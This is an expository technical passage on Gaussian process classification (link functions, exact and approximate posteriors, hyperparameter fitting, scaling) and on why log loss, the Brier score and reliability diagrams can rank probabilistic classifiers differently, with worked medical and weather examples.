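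*Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) examines what happens when the length-scale ℓ is extreme. As ℓ goes to 0, the values of f at different inputs become independent, so one patient's label gives no information about another's. As ℓ goes to infinity, f becomes constant, so all patients have the same risk, like repeated tosses of one coin. With several measurements per patient, each measurement can have its own length-scale, and one with a very large length-scale has almost no influence.

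The radial basis function kernel also makes f smooth, with derivatives of every order. If a disease abruptly becomes much more common at a certain age, this kernel describes the risk poorly, and a kernel that gives rougher functions would be better.

### From the hidden function to labels

A link function converts the hidden value into a probability. (Statisticians often reserve this name for the inverse function.) Two options are the logistic function σ from logistic regression and the probit link Φ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a patient with f(x) = 2, the probit link gives a 97.7% chance of being ill and the logistic link gives 88.1%.

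The two links differ most when a label strongly contradicts f. If f(x) = −5 and the patient is ill, the log loss is about 5 with the logistic link and about 15 with the probit link. A few wrong labels can therefore distort the fit more with the probit link, but that link makes some of the mathematics much simpler. With more than two classes, the usual model has one hidden function per class and turns their values into probabilities with the softmax function.

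The label yᵢ of training patient i is +1 if the patient is ill and −1 if the patient is healthy. Because Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z), the probability of the label is Φ(yᵢf(xᵢ)) in both cases. The model assumes that the labels are independent once f is known, so the likelihood of all n labels is the product of these terms.

The output variance v also determines how extreme the probabilities are before any data are observed. If v = 1, f(x) is a standard normal variable, so Φ(f(x)) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is the uniform prior from the coin example. If v = 4, the probability is above 0.9 for about 26% of the functions in the prior and below 0.1 for another 26%. Choosing a higher output variance therefore means assuming that the measurements nearly determine the class.

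### From the posterior to a prediction

Let **f** be the list of hidden values at the n training inputs, and let K be the n × n matrix of their covariances under the kernel. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of **f** is proportional to

N(**f**; 0, K) · Φ(y₁f₁) · Φ(y₂f₂) · ... · Φ(yₙfₙ),

where N(**f**; 0, K) is the normal density with mean 0 and covariance K.

The classifier uses the kernel to apply this information to a new patient with measurements x\*. Let **k** be the list of covariances between f(x\*) and the training values. If **f** were known, f(x\*) would be normal with mean **k**ᵀK⁻¹**f** and variance k(x\*, x\*) − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**. With a single training patient whose correlation with the new one is r, the mean is rf₁ and the variance is v(1 − r²). The classifier averages this normal distribution over the posterior of **f** to get a distribution for f(x\*), then averages Φ(f(x\*))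 over that distribution.

If f(x\*) has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the probit link gives a simple result:

P(ill) = Φ(μ / √(1 + s²)).

To see why, let ε be a standard normal variable that is independent of f(x\*). For a given value of f(x\*), the sum f(x\*) + ε is above 0 with probability Φ(f(x\*)), by the definition of Φ. Across all values of f(x\*), the sum is normal with mean μ and variance 1 + s², so it is above 0 with probability Φ(μ/√(1 + s²)).

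Suppose two patients both have μ = 2. The first resembles many training patients and has s² = 0.1, while the second resembles few and has s² = 8. The first gets a probability of Φ(2/√1.1) = 0.97, and the second gets Φ(2/3) = 0.75. Both get the same predicted class because it depends only on the sign of μ. A classifier that used μ alone would give both patients a probability of 0.977.

The variance also shows whether a probability of 0.5 comes from a lack of data or from noise. It is large for a patient unlike anyone in the training set and small for one who resembles hundreds of training patients, half of them ill.

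### One positive training case

The predictive probability has an exact formula when there is only one training patient, who is ill. Let v = 4, and let d be the distance between this patient and a new one.

The derivation uses the same trick with added noise, which Cao, Durante and Genton (2020), in *Scalable Computation of Predictive Probabilities in Probit Models with Gaussian Process Priors*, apply to any number of training cases. Let z₁ = f(x₁) + ε₁ and z\* = f(x\*) + ε\*, where ε₁ and ε\* are independent standard normal variables. A patient is ill exactly when his or her z is positive. The probability we want is therefore

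P(z\* > 0 | z₁ > 0) = P(z₁ > 0 and z\* > 0) / P(z₁ > 0).

The denominator is 1/2, because z₁ is symmetric around 0. For the numerator, note that z₁ and z\* each have variance 4 + 1 = 5, and that their covariance is 4·exp(−d²/2ℓ²), since the noise terms are independent. Their correlation is

ρ = 0.8 · exp(−d²/2ℓ²).

Only the signs matter, so we can rescale both variables to have variance 1. We can then write them as u and ρu + √(1 − ρ²)·w, where u and w are independent standard normal variables. The point (u, w) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Each of the two conditions holds on one side of a line through the origin, and both hold in a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin ρ. Dividing by the full angle 2π gives

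P(z₁ > 0 and z\* > 0) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

This result is usually called Sheppard's theorem, although Stieltjes proposed it earlier, according to *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010). Dividing by 1/2 gives the predictive probability:

P(ill) = 1/2 + arcsin(0.8 · exp(−d²/2ℓ²)) / π.

For a general output variance v, the 0.8 becomes v/(1 + v). The table shows the predictive probability for three output variances.

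| Distance from the ill patient | v = 1 | v = 4 | v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.795 | 0.955 |
| 1 length-scale | 0.598 | 0.661 | 0.705 |
| 2 length-scales | 0.522 | 0.535 | 0.543 |
| 3 length-scales | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.504 |

With v = 1, a new patient with the same measurements has a 2/3 probability of being ill, just as a coin with a uniform prior has a 2/3 probability of landing heads again after one head. With v = 4 the patient's probability is 0.795, because under this prior most risks are close to 0 or 1, and one ill patient suggests that this risk is close to 1.

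Maximum likelihood would make f(x₁) as large as possible, so a new patient with the same measurements would get a probability of 1. The probabilities for other patients depend on which functions are allowed. If only constant functions are allowed, every patient gets 1. If f has the form wx and the ill patient has x = 1, patients with a positive x get 1 and those with a negative x get 0.

### Far from the training data

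The predictive probability is almost exactly 0.5 at three length-scales from the only training patient. This follows from assuming a zero mean and a kernel that decays to 0 with distance, and is not learned from data. Far from all the training inputs, f(x\*) is almost uncorrelated with the training values, so its distribution is close to the prior. The prior is symmetric around 0, so it gives an average probability of 0.5.

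If we change the mean, the classifier returns to a different probability far from the data. With v = 4, a constant mean of −4.59 gives Φ(−4.59/√5) = 0.02, which would suit a disease that affects 2% of patients.

If we change the kernel, the classifier may not return to the prior. Suppose f(x) = wx, where w has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 4. This is also a Gaussian process, with the linear kernel k(x, x′) = 4xx′. After one ill patient at x = 1, a new patient at x = 1 gets a probability of 0.795, as with the radial basis function kernel. But the probability rises to 0.852 at x = 10 and stays near that value for larger x. For large negative x, it levels off at 0.148.

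The probability doesn't approach 1 as x grows, because the standard deviation of wx grows in proportion to x, as its mean does. With more data, the limit can still come very close to 1. If the posterior of w is roughly normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the probability far out on the positive side is Φ(3) = 0.9987. So averaging over functions does not by itself make a classifier uncertain far from the data; the kernel also has to decay with distance.

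If the risk keeps rising with the measurement, the linear kernel is the better choice, and the radial basis function kernel gives probabilities that are much too cautious at high values. One can also add the two kernels, which assumes a linear trend plus local deviations. Far from the data, the deviations return to their prior, but the trend continues.

### Why the posterior needs approximation

In Gaussian process regression, where the observations are numbers with normal noise, the posterior is normal and all the averages have simple formulas. In classification, the normal prior is multiplied by terms such as Φ(yᵢfᵢ), so the posterior is not normal. With one ill patient and v = 4, the posterior density of f₁ is 2·N(f₁; 0, 4)·Φ(f₁). The label makes negative values much less probable and leaves a long tail of positive ones, so the mean of 1.43 is well above the most probable value, 1.06.

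The exact formula also becomes harder to use as the number of training cases grows. With two training patients, the predictive probability can still be written using arcsines. If both are ill and have the same measurements as the new patient, it is 0.871. With three, the formula contains an integral that one generally has to evaluate numerically. Cao and colleagues show that with n training cases and a probit link, the probability is the ratio of two normal probabilities, one in n + 1 dimensions and one in n. The prediction therefore has a closed form, but the two probabilities in it are hard to compute.

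Both probabilities in the ratio are tiny when n is large, and the error in estimating them can be as large as the probabilities. Cao and colleagues reduce the error in the ratio by using the same random samples for the numerator and the denominator. They also approximate blocks of the covariance matrix with simpler ones, which makes the calculation possible in tens of thousands of dimensions.

*Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) shows that the posterior with a probit link is a skew Gaussian process, a generalisation of the Gaussian process that allows asymmetric distributions. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems*, sample from this posterior by adding a normal variable to a transformed normal variable that is restricted to certain values. They only need to sample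 the hidden values at the training inputs, and can then reuse these samples for every new patient.

Most other methods replace the posterior of **f** with a normal distribution that has some mean **m** and covariance A. The distribution of f(x\*) is then normal too, with

μ = **k**ᵀK⁻¹**m** and s² = k(x\*, x\*) − **k**ᵀ(K⁻¹ − K⁻¹AK⁻¹)**k**,

and the formula Φ(μ/√(1 + s²)) gives the prediction. The methods differ in how they choose **m** and A.

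**The Laplace approximation** centers the normal distribution on the peak of the posterior. The log posterior is concave for both links, so it has only one peak. Newton's method finds it by repeatedly fitting a quadratic to the log posterior and moving to the quadratic's maximum. The curvature at the peak determines the covariance, A = (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where W is a diagonal matrix containing the curvature of the negative log-likelihood. In the example with one ill patient, the peak is at 1.06 and the variance is 1.66. A new patient with the same measurements then gets a probability of 0.742, compared with the exact value of 0.795.

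The Laplace approximation is too cautious here because the peak of a skewed posterior is closer to 0 than most of the probability is. *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) gives an example with an output variance of 25, where the peak is at 1.85 and the mean is at 3.91. The approximation gives 0.77, while the exact answer is 0.91. Kuss and Rasmussen explain that the problem persists with many training cases because the peak stays near 0 while most of the probability lies far from 0.

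**Expectation propagation** tries to match the mean and variance of the posterior instead. It replaces each likelihood term Φ(yᵢfᵢ) with a factor shaped like a normal density, and improves these factors one at a time:

1. Remove the factor for case i from the current approximation.
2. Multiply what is left by the exact term Φ(yᵢfᵢ), and compute the mean and variance of fᵢ under the result. The probit link has formulas for both.
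3. Choose a new factor for case i that gives the approximation the same mean and variance for fᵢ.
4. Move on to the next case, and keep cycling through the cases until the factors stop changing.

With a single training case, one update is enough to give the exact mean, 1.43, and the exact variance, 1.96. The prediction, 0.797, still differs slightly from the exact value, 0.795, because the true posterior isn't normal. Kuss and Rasmussen could not prove that the procedure always converges for this model, but they never saw it fail to.

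**Variational inference** turns the problem into an optimisation. It looks for the normal distribution q that maximises

Σᵢ E_q[log Φ(yᵢfᵢ)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is larger when q puts more probability on hidden values that fit the labels. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much q differs from the prior. The expression cannot exceed the log of the marginal likelihood, which is the model's probability for all the training labels together. The gap between the expression and this limit is the divergence of q from the exact posterior, so raising the expression brings q closer to the posterior. A general normal distribution over 1,000 hidden values has about 500,000 parameters, but Nickisch and Rasmussen show that 2,000 are enough to describe the best one.

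**Markov chain Monte Carlo** generates a sequence of values for **f** without assuming that the posterior is normal. It randomly modifies the current value, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the sequence visit every region in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the predictions over the sequence approaches the exact answer as the sequence gets longer. Nickisch and Rasmussen therefore use this method as the standard for judging the faster ones, and of those they almost always prefer expectation propagation.

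### Choosing the length-scale and output variance

The length-scale and output variance are hyperparameters, meaning that they describe the prior and not one particular function. Developers usually choose them by maximising the marginal likelihood,

p(**y**) = ∫ p(**y** | **f**) p(**f**) d**f**.

The marginal likelihood is the likelihood of the labels averaged over all the functions in the prior. It has an exact formula for two training patients. If both are ill, it is the probability that z₁ and z₂ are both positive, which is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). With v = 4, this rises from 0.25 for a very short length-scale to 0.398 for a very long one. If one patient is ill and the other healthy, the marginal likelihood is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π), which falls from 0.25 to 0.102 over the same range. A long length-scale therefore gives a higher marginal likelihood when neighbours have the same label, and a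 short one does when their labels differ.

A model that has learned nothing gives every label a probability of 1/2, so its marginal likelihood for n cases is 2⁻ⁿ. In general, the marginal likelihood is the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Minus its logarithm is therefore the total log loss from predicting each training label using only the earlier ones. The marginal likelihood can therefore penalise a prior that is too flexible, even though it uses no held-out data.

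The method averages over functions but uses a single value for each hyperparameter, so it can be overconfident for the same reason as any other point estimate. If the two ill patients are the only training data, the marginal likelihood is highest when both the length-scale and the output variance go to infinity. The classifier then gives every new patient a probability of 1. More data and a mixture of labels rule out this extreme, but with few training cases the fitted hyperparameters can still be far off.

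*On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems. The marginal likelihood often has several local maxima, and a standard optimiser may stop at a bad one. Maximising it also finds only the best settings for the given kernel, without indicating whether that kernel suits the data. Johnson and colleagues recommend optimising the logarithms of the hyperparameters to make the search easier. One can also put a prior on the hyperparameters, but they note that a prior that works well across problems is hard to find. The fully Bayesian solution is to average over the hyperparameters as well, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which takes much more computation.

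### Large data sets

The calculations above involve inverting an n × n matrix or solving equations with it. The time this takes grows with n³, so a dataset with ten times as many patients takes about a thousand times as long. With 100,000 patients, the matrix K has ten billion entries and takes up 80 gigabytes in double precision. In Kuss and Rasmussen's 2005 experiments, the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation each took a few minutes on several hundred cases, while a single estimate of the marginal likelihood by Markov chain Monte Carlo could take several hours.

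The usual remedy is to summarise the function by its values at M inputs, called inducing points, where M is much smaller than n. The classifier learns a distribution for these values, and the kernel determines the rest of the function from them, just as it did from the training values. The computation then grows with nM² instead of n³. *RAVEN* (2025), a system for checking possible exoplanets, uses a representative subset of its data as inducing points. *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification* (Williams, Tetali and colleagues, 2026) lets the inducing points lie anywhere and optimises their positions together with the hyperparameters.

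Inducing points work well with variational inference because its objective is a sum over training cases plus a term that involves only the M values. An optimiser can therefore process a small batch of cases at a time. But M points may be too few to describe a complicated function. With a decaying kernel, the classifier also returns to its prior in regions far from any inducing point, even if those regions contain plenty of training data.

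### Turning classification into regression

The approximations above take a lot of computation, partly because they have to refine the posterior repeatedly. Regression doesn't need this, so one shortcut is to code the labels as 0 and 1 and treat them as ordinary numbers with normally distributed noise. This is fast, but the predictions can fall below 0 or above 1, and they need recalibration to give usable probabilities.

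*Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification* (Milios, Camoriano and colleagues, 2018) first transforms the labels to make normal noise a more reasonable assumption. It represents each label by a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several classes. The observed class gets a parameter of 1 + α and every other class gets α, where α is a small positive number. With two classes and α = 0.01, the observed class has an average probability of 1.01/1.02 = 0.99.

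One way to draw probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution is to draw an independent gamma variable for each class, with that class's parameter as its shape, and divide each by their sum. Milios and colleagues replace each gamma variable with a log-normal one that has the same mean and variance. The logarithm of a log-normal variable is normal, so each label now gives a normal observation for every class. If a is the parameter of a class, the observation and its noise variance are

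ỹ = log a − σ̃²/2 and σ̃² = log(1 + 1/a).

With α = 0.01, the observed class gets a target of −0.33 with a noise variance of 0.69. Every other class gets a target of −6.91 with a noise variance of 4.62. The classifier then fits a separate Gaussian process regression, which has an exact solution, for each class. For a new patient, it draws samples of the hidden values, applies the softmax function to each sample and averages the resulting probabilities.

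The log-normal replacement is least accurate when parameters are small, as they are for every class that wasn't observed. With one training case, an output variance of 4 for each hidden function and α = 0.01, the method gives a new case with the same measurements a probability of about 0.89 of belonging to the same class. Exact averaging with the same prior and a softmax link gives 0.76. The transformed label therefore counts as stronger evidence than the original one, though fitting the hyperparameters to real data can partly compensate.

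α also needs to be chosen with care. A larger α brings the classes' targets closer together, which makes them easier to fit and tends to raise the regression's marginal likelihood even if the classifier gets worse. Milios and colleagues therefore choose the α with the lowest log loss on the training labels, and found that no single value was best for all their data sets. Since the regression has an exact solution, it combines easily with inducing points. Milios and colleagues used 200 inducing points for a data set with four million training cases.

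Williams and colleagues remove the log-normal step. They move each label slightly away from certainty, for example from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.01), and use a reversible map to turn these probabilities into coordinates that can take any real value. With two classes, the coordinate is the log-odds divided by √2, so the target is 3.25 for one class and −3.25 for the other. A Gaussian process regression with a fixed noise variance fits these targets, and the inverse map turns samples of its predictions back into probabilities. The method needs one fewer hidden function than there are classes. The regression is exact, but the noise variance and the size of the label shift are modelling choices, and both affect how confident the classifier is.

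## How can log loss, mean squared error and reliability diagrams disagree?

Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have a 0.9 probability of having a disease and the other half have a 0.1 probability. Model C gives every patient a risk of 0.5. Model D is overconfident and gives the two groups risks of 0.97 and 0.03. Model E is underconfident and gives them 0.82 and 0.18. With so many patients that chance plays no part, the three models have these results:

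| Model | Stated risks | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| D | 0.97 or 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.0949 | 0.378 |
| E | 0.82 or 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.0964 | 0.350 |

C has the lowest calibration error, D the lowest Brier score (the mean squared error) and E the lowest log loss. In a reliability diagram, C has a single point on the diagonal, while D and E each have two points off it. A developer could make any of the three models look best by choosing which one measure to report.

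### What scores reward besides calibration

C wins only on calibration. To see why it does so badly on the other two measures, we can split the Brier score into parts, as Murphy did in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Suppose that nⱼ of the N cases have a stated probability of pⱼ, that ȳⱼ is the frequency of the disease among them, and that ȳ is its overall frequency. Then the Brier score equals

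Σⱼ (nⱼ/N)(pⱼ − ȳⱼ)² − Σⱼ (nⱼ/N)(ȳⱼ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

Murphy called these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so a higher value is worse, despite the name. Resolution is higher when the model sorts patients into groups with very different frequencies of disease. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every model.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
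|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.0049 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0949 |
| E | 0.0064 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0964 |

Miscalibration adds less than 0.01 to the loss of D and E, and separating the two groups reduces it by 0.16. C gets no such reduction, so its grouping loss is 0.16.

A good Brier score or log loss is therefore weak evidence of good calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) notes that complex models can reach a low loss mainly by being accurate. Conversely, one can improve calibration by discarding information. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues describe a developer who replaces a network's probabilities with two fixed values, one for scans it classifies as malignant and one for those it classifies as benign, both taken from its error rates on validation data. The result is well calibrated, but doctors can no longer tell a clear case from a doubtful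 one from these probabilities.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that every proper score has a reliability term and a resolution term. For log loss, the uncertainty in our example is 0.693, and D and E both have a resolution of 0.368. The reliability term is 0.053 for D and 0.025 for E, so D is worse calibrated than E if we measure the gaps in log loss, although it is better calibrated if we measure them in squared error.

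Zhu and Ebert note that recalibration repairs only the reliability term. Recalibrating C would change nothing. If the hospital recalibrated D and E, both would give risks of 0.9 and 0.1, with a Brier score of 0.09 and a log loss of 0.325, so the conflict between them would disappear.

### Errors towards certainty and towards uncertainty

D and E differ only in the direction and size of their errors. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) works out how such errors affect several proper scores. Suppose an event has true probability q, with q above 0.5. Forecasts of q + γ and q − γ have the same expected Brier score, q(1 − q) + γ², but the forecast of q − γ, which is closer to 0.5, always has the lower expected log loss. For q = 0.9, forecasts of 0.97 and 0.83 both have an expected Brier score of 0.0949, while their expected log losses are 0.378 and 0.345.

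The reason is how fast each score rises as a forecast f moves away from q. The expected Brier score has a slope of 2(f − q), which depends only on the size of the error. The expected log loss has a slope of

(f − q) / (f(1 − f)).

The denominator, f(1 − f), is 0.148 at f = 0.82 and 0.029 at f = 0.97, so for an error of a given size, the log loss increases about five times as fast at 0.97.

A cautious forecast can therefore have a lower log loss than a confident one even if its error is somewhat larger. Machete proves that for any error towards uncertainty, there is a range of smaller errors towards certainty that give a better Brier score but a worse log loss. For E's error of 0.08, this range runs from about 0.054 to 0.08, which includes D's error of 0.07. If D's risks had been 0.95 and 0.05, it would have scored better than E on both measures.

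D and E always predict the same class, so they are wrong about the same patients. D has the lower loss when the prediction is right, and E has the lower loss when it is wrong. In a test with 1,000 patients, D has the better Brier score if fewer than 105 predictions are wrong, but it has the better log loss only if fewer than 86 are. At the expected number of wrong predictions, 100, D has the better Brier score and E has the better log loss.

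Machete also considers the spherical score, which divides the probability of the class that occurred by the length of the vector of all class probabilities. Of two forecasts with equal errors in opposite directions, the more certain one gets the better spherical score, which is the opposite of what happens with log loss.

Log loss can favour the more confident of two models. If two forecasts are both too uncertain, the sharper one has the lower log loss, and justified certainty reduces log loss substantially. For example, one calibrated model could give half of its patients a risk of 0.75 and half a risk of 0.25, while another calibrated model identifies the outcome with certainty for 22% of patients and gives everyone else a risk of 0.5. The first model has the better Brier score, 0.1875 against 0.195, but the second has the better log loss, 0.541 against 0.562. Because both models are already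 calibrated, recalibration would not resolve this conflict.

### Scores as averages over decisions

The decisions that each score represents help explain both kinds of conflict. Suppose that treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c and failing to treat an ill one incurs a loss of 1 − c. A doctor should then treat patients whose risk of illness is above c. If the true risk is q, the expected loss from the wrong decision is |c − q| higher than from the right one.

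For a patient with a true risk of 0.9, D's estimate of 0.97 leads to the wrong decision if c is between 0.9 and 0.97, and E's estimate of 0.82 does so if c is between 0.82 and 0.9. Adding up the extra loss over all values of c, with equal weight, and doubling the result gives 0.0049 for D and 0.0064 for E, which are their reliability terms in the Brier score.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) sets out the corresponding result for log loss, which weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)). This is the same as giving equal weight to equal intervals of the log-odds of c, so log loss puts more weight than the Brier score does on decisions in which one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. On the log-odds scale, the thresholds that D gets wrong cover an interval of 1.28, and those that E gets wrong cover 0.68.

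Every proper score for two classes is a weighted average over such thresholds, so a model that does at least as well as another at every threshold cannot have a worse expected value on any proper score. One can check whether a model does this well with a Murphy diagram, which plots the average loss from a model's decisions against the threshold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of how researchers estimate the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, uses these diagrams to compare statistical models.

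In our example, E is at least as good as C at every threshold. Doctors using C make the wrong decision about high-risk patients whenever the threshold is between 0.5 and 0.9, and E causes mistakes about these patients only within that range. For low-risk patients too, E causes mistakes only at thresholds where C does. So C's perfect calibration gives no decision-maker a reason to choose it over E. D, however, is worse than C at some thresholds. At 0.95, for example, D leads doctors to treat patients with a true risk of 0.9, whom C correctly leaves untreated. The curves of D and E also cross, so the choice between them depends on the decision.

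### One confident mistake

The squared error on a single case cannot exceed 1, but the log loss has no upper limit. If a model gives the true class a probability of 0.0001, the loss on that case is 9.2. If it gives the true class a probability of 0, the loss is infinite, and so is the average over the test set, however good the other predictions are.

Software usually avoids an infinite log loss by replacing a predicted probability of 0 with a tiny positive number. The reported log loss depends partly on this minimum. A mistake made with complete certainty has a log loss of 16.1 if the minimum is 10⁻⁷ and 34.5 if it is 10⁻¹⁵. In a test set of 1,000 cases, one such mistake adds 0.016 or 0.035 to the average, which is enough to reverse a close comparison. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from ensembles of decision trees, reports the Brier score alongside log loss partly because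 the Brier score needs no such minimum.

Wrong labels cause a similar problem. Suppose a model gives the true class a probability of 0.9999 for each of 1,000 patients, but a clerk has recorded one diagnosis incorrectly. That patient contributes about ninety times as much to the log loss as the other 999 combined.

*Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (Merkle and Steyvers, 2013) compares ten people who forecast the same 21 world events on a public website. Their rankings by Brier score and by log loss had a correlation of only 0.15. One forecaster, who often gave extreme probabilities, ranked third by Brier score and last by log loss. With so few questions, one bad forecast can have a large effect. A probability of 0.0001 for an event that happens adds 0.44 to the average log loss over 21 questions, but less than 0.05 to the mean squared error. The correlation might well be higher with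 more questions.

Because its penalty is bounded, the Brier score can favour forecasts that rule out rare events. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) consider an event with a true probability of 0.001, about what researchers had estimated for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck in 2009. A forecast of exactly 0 has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.002. Someone who calls the earthquake impossible therefore has a better expected score than someone who puts its probability at 0.003, although only the second forecast gives any warning. The forecast of 0 has an infinite expected log loss. Serafini and colleagues suggest that log loss may suit alarm systems better, because overconfidence there can lead to deaths.

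### Reliability diagrams and calibration errors as estimates

So far we have assumed that we know the true frequencies, but in practice we have to estimate them from a limited test set. The Brier score and log loss are averages over the test cases. A reliability diagram, however, requires the frequency of the outcome at each stated probability, and most classifiers rarely give two cases exactly the same probability.

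*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that without bins, if all stated probabilities are different, each group in Murphy's formula contains one case. The frequency in each group is then 0 or 1, so the reliability term equals the entire Brier score, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

A reliability diagram usually groups forecasts into bins, and the result depends on how one chooses them. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, note that researchers usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins but have not agreed on a number, or on whether bins should have equal widths or equal numbers of cases. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, the capital of Niger, and the diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked drastically different.

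Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose that half the patients in a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 have a stated risk of 0.62 and half have a stated risk of 0.68, and that the disease occurs in 72% of the first group and 58% of the second. Every stated risk is wrong by 0.1, but the average risk and the observed frequency are both 0.65, so the bin appears perfectly calibrated. If we put all patients into a single bin, even D and E have a calibration error of 0.

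Narrow bins, by contrast, inflate the ECE. It counts every gap as positive, so chance deviations in small bins add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model gives probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is tested on 1,000 cases, its ECE will average about 0.03 with ten bins and about 0.1 with a hundred. The second value is higher than D's true calibration error of 0.07.

Sampling error can make a worse model look better calibrated than a perfect one. Suppose a test set contains 50 patients from each of our two groups. A model that predicts the true risks of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average ECE of about 0.033. C's average is only about 0.024, because all its patients are in one bin, where chance deviations in the two groups partly cancel. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) calls a calibration measure truthful if predicting the true probabilities always gives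 the best expected score, and notes that no earlier calibration measure was perfectly truthful. Mean squared error is truthful, but it doesn't measure calibration alone, so C scores 0.25 even though it is calibrated.

An average can also hide large errors in small groups. If a model gives 1% of patients a risk of 0.9 when half of them are ill, and gives everyone else accurate risks, its calibration error is only 0.004. But that 1% may be the patients who receive risky treatment because of the model. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) warns that the perfect ECE of a constant base-rate forecast is especially misleading when one class is much more common than the other.

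Errors in different groups can also cancel. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a model whose overall reliability diagram was close to the diagonal, although the model was underconfident by 0.05 on questions with three to five options and overconfident by 0.22 on those with eleven or more. Separate diagrams for each group revealed these errors, but such diagrams need more data.

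*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states a theorem that no method can estimate the calibration error accurately for every possible distribution of cases, however large the sample. For example, a model might give every patient a slightly different risk close to 0.5. If each patient has about a 50% chance of being ill, the model is calibrated and its average squared calibration error is 0. But if everyone with a stated risk of 0.50012 is ill, everyone with 0.50013 is healthy, and so on without any pattern, the error is 0.25. When no stated risk occurs twice in the test set, the data look the same in both cases, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them.

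The second world is absurd. Good estimates are possible if the true frequency changes reasonably smoothly with the stated probability, and the methods below all rely on some assumption of this kind.

### Better diagrams and estimates

Dimitriadis and colleagues assume that a higher stated probability never comes with a lower true frequency. They apply isotonic regression, which fits the step function used for recalibration, to the test data and plot the result against the stated probabilities. Each flat step acts as a bin, so the data determine the number and width of the bins. In simulations, this method estimated the true frequencies more accurately than fixed bins or bins with equal numbers of cases, at every sample size they tried.

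A 90% band around the diagonal of a reliability diagram can show which deviations could be due to chance. One way to compute it is to assume that the stated probabilities are right, use them to simulate new outcomes many times, and redraw the diagram each time. At each stated probability, the band contains the middle 90% of the simulated curves. A curve far outside the band is evidence of miscalibration. However, because the band applies to each probability separately, a calibrated model's curve will leave it somewhere more than 10% of the time. The method also assumes that cases are independent, which is doubtful for rain on consecutive days.

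For one of the forecasts in Niamey, from the European weather centre's main model, isotonic regression assigned 0.48 to every stated probability between about 0.40 and 0.81. It rained after roughly half of these forecasts, whether the stated probability was 45% or 80%.

The same method splits any proper score into three parts. One recalibrates the forecasts with isotonic regression and calculates the score again. The improvement is the miscalibration. The difference between the recalibrated score and the score of a constant base-rate forecast is the discrimination, which corresponds to Murphy's resolution. Neither part can be negative. The results for Niamey in Brier scores were:

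| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Past rainfall frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Corrected weather model | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The European model separated wet days from dry ones better than past rainfall frequencies did, but its miscalibration outweighed this advantage and made it score worse than a constant forecast. Recalibration appears to lower its score to 0.200, better than the original logistic regression's, when the recalibration map is fitted to the same 86 days. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that such decompositions overestimate how much recalibration could improve the score.

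Kängsepp and colleagues show that even the ordinary ECE involves fitting a map to the test data. Within each bin, the map is the line parallel to the diagonal that best fits the outcomes, and the ECE equals the average distance of these lines from the diagonal. The choice of the number of bins can therefore cause overfitting, so they propose making it by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the lines on part of the data and tests them on the rest. They also found that isotonic regression, Platt scaling and beta calibration fitted to the test data usually came closer to the true frequencies than ordinary bins did.

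Chatterjee and Barber avoid bins altogether. They sort the n test cases by stated probability, multiply each case's error by that of the next case, and average the products:

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁).

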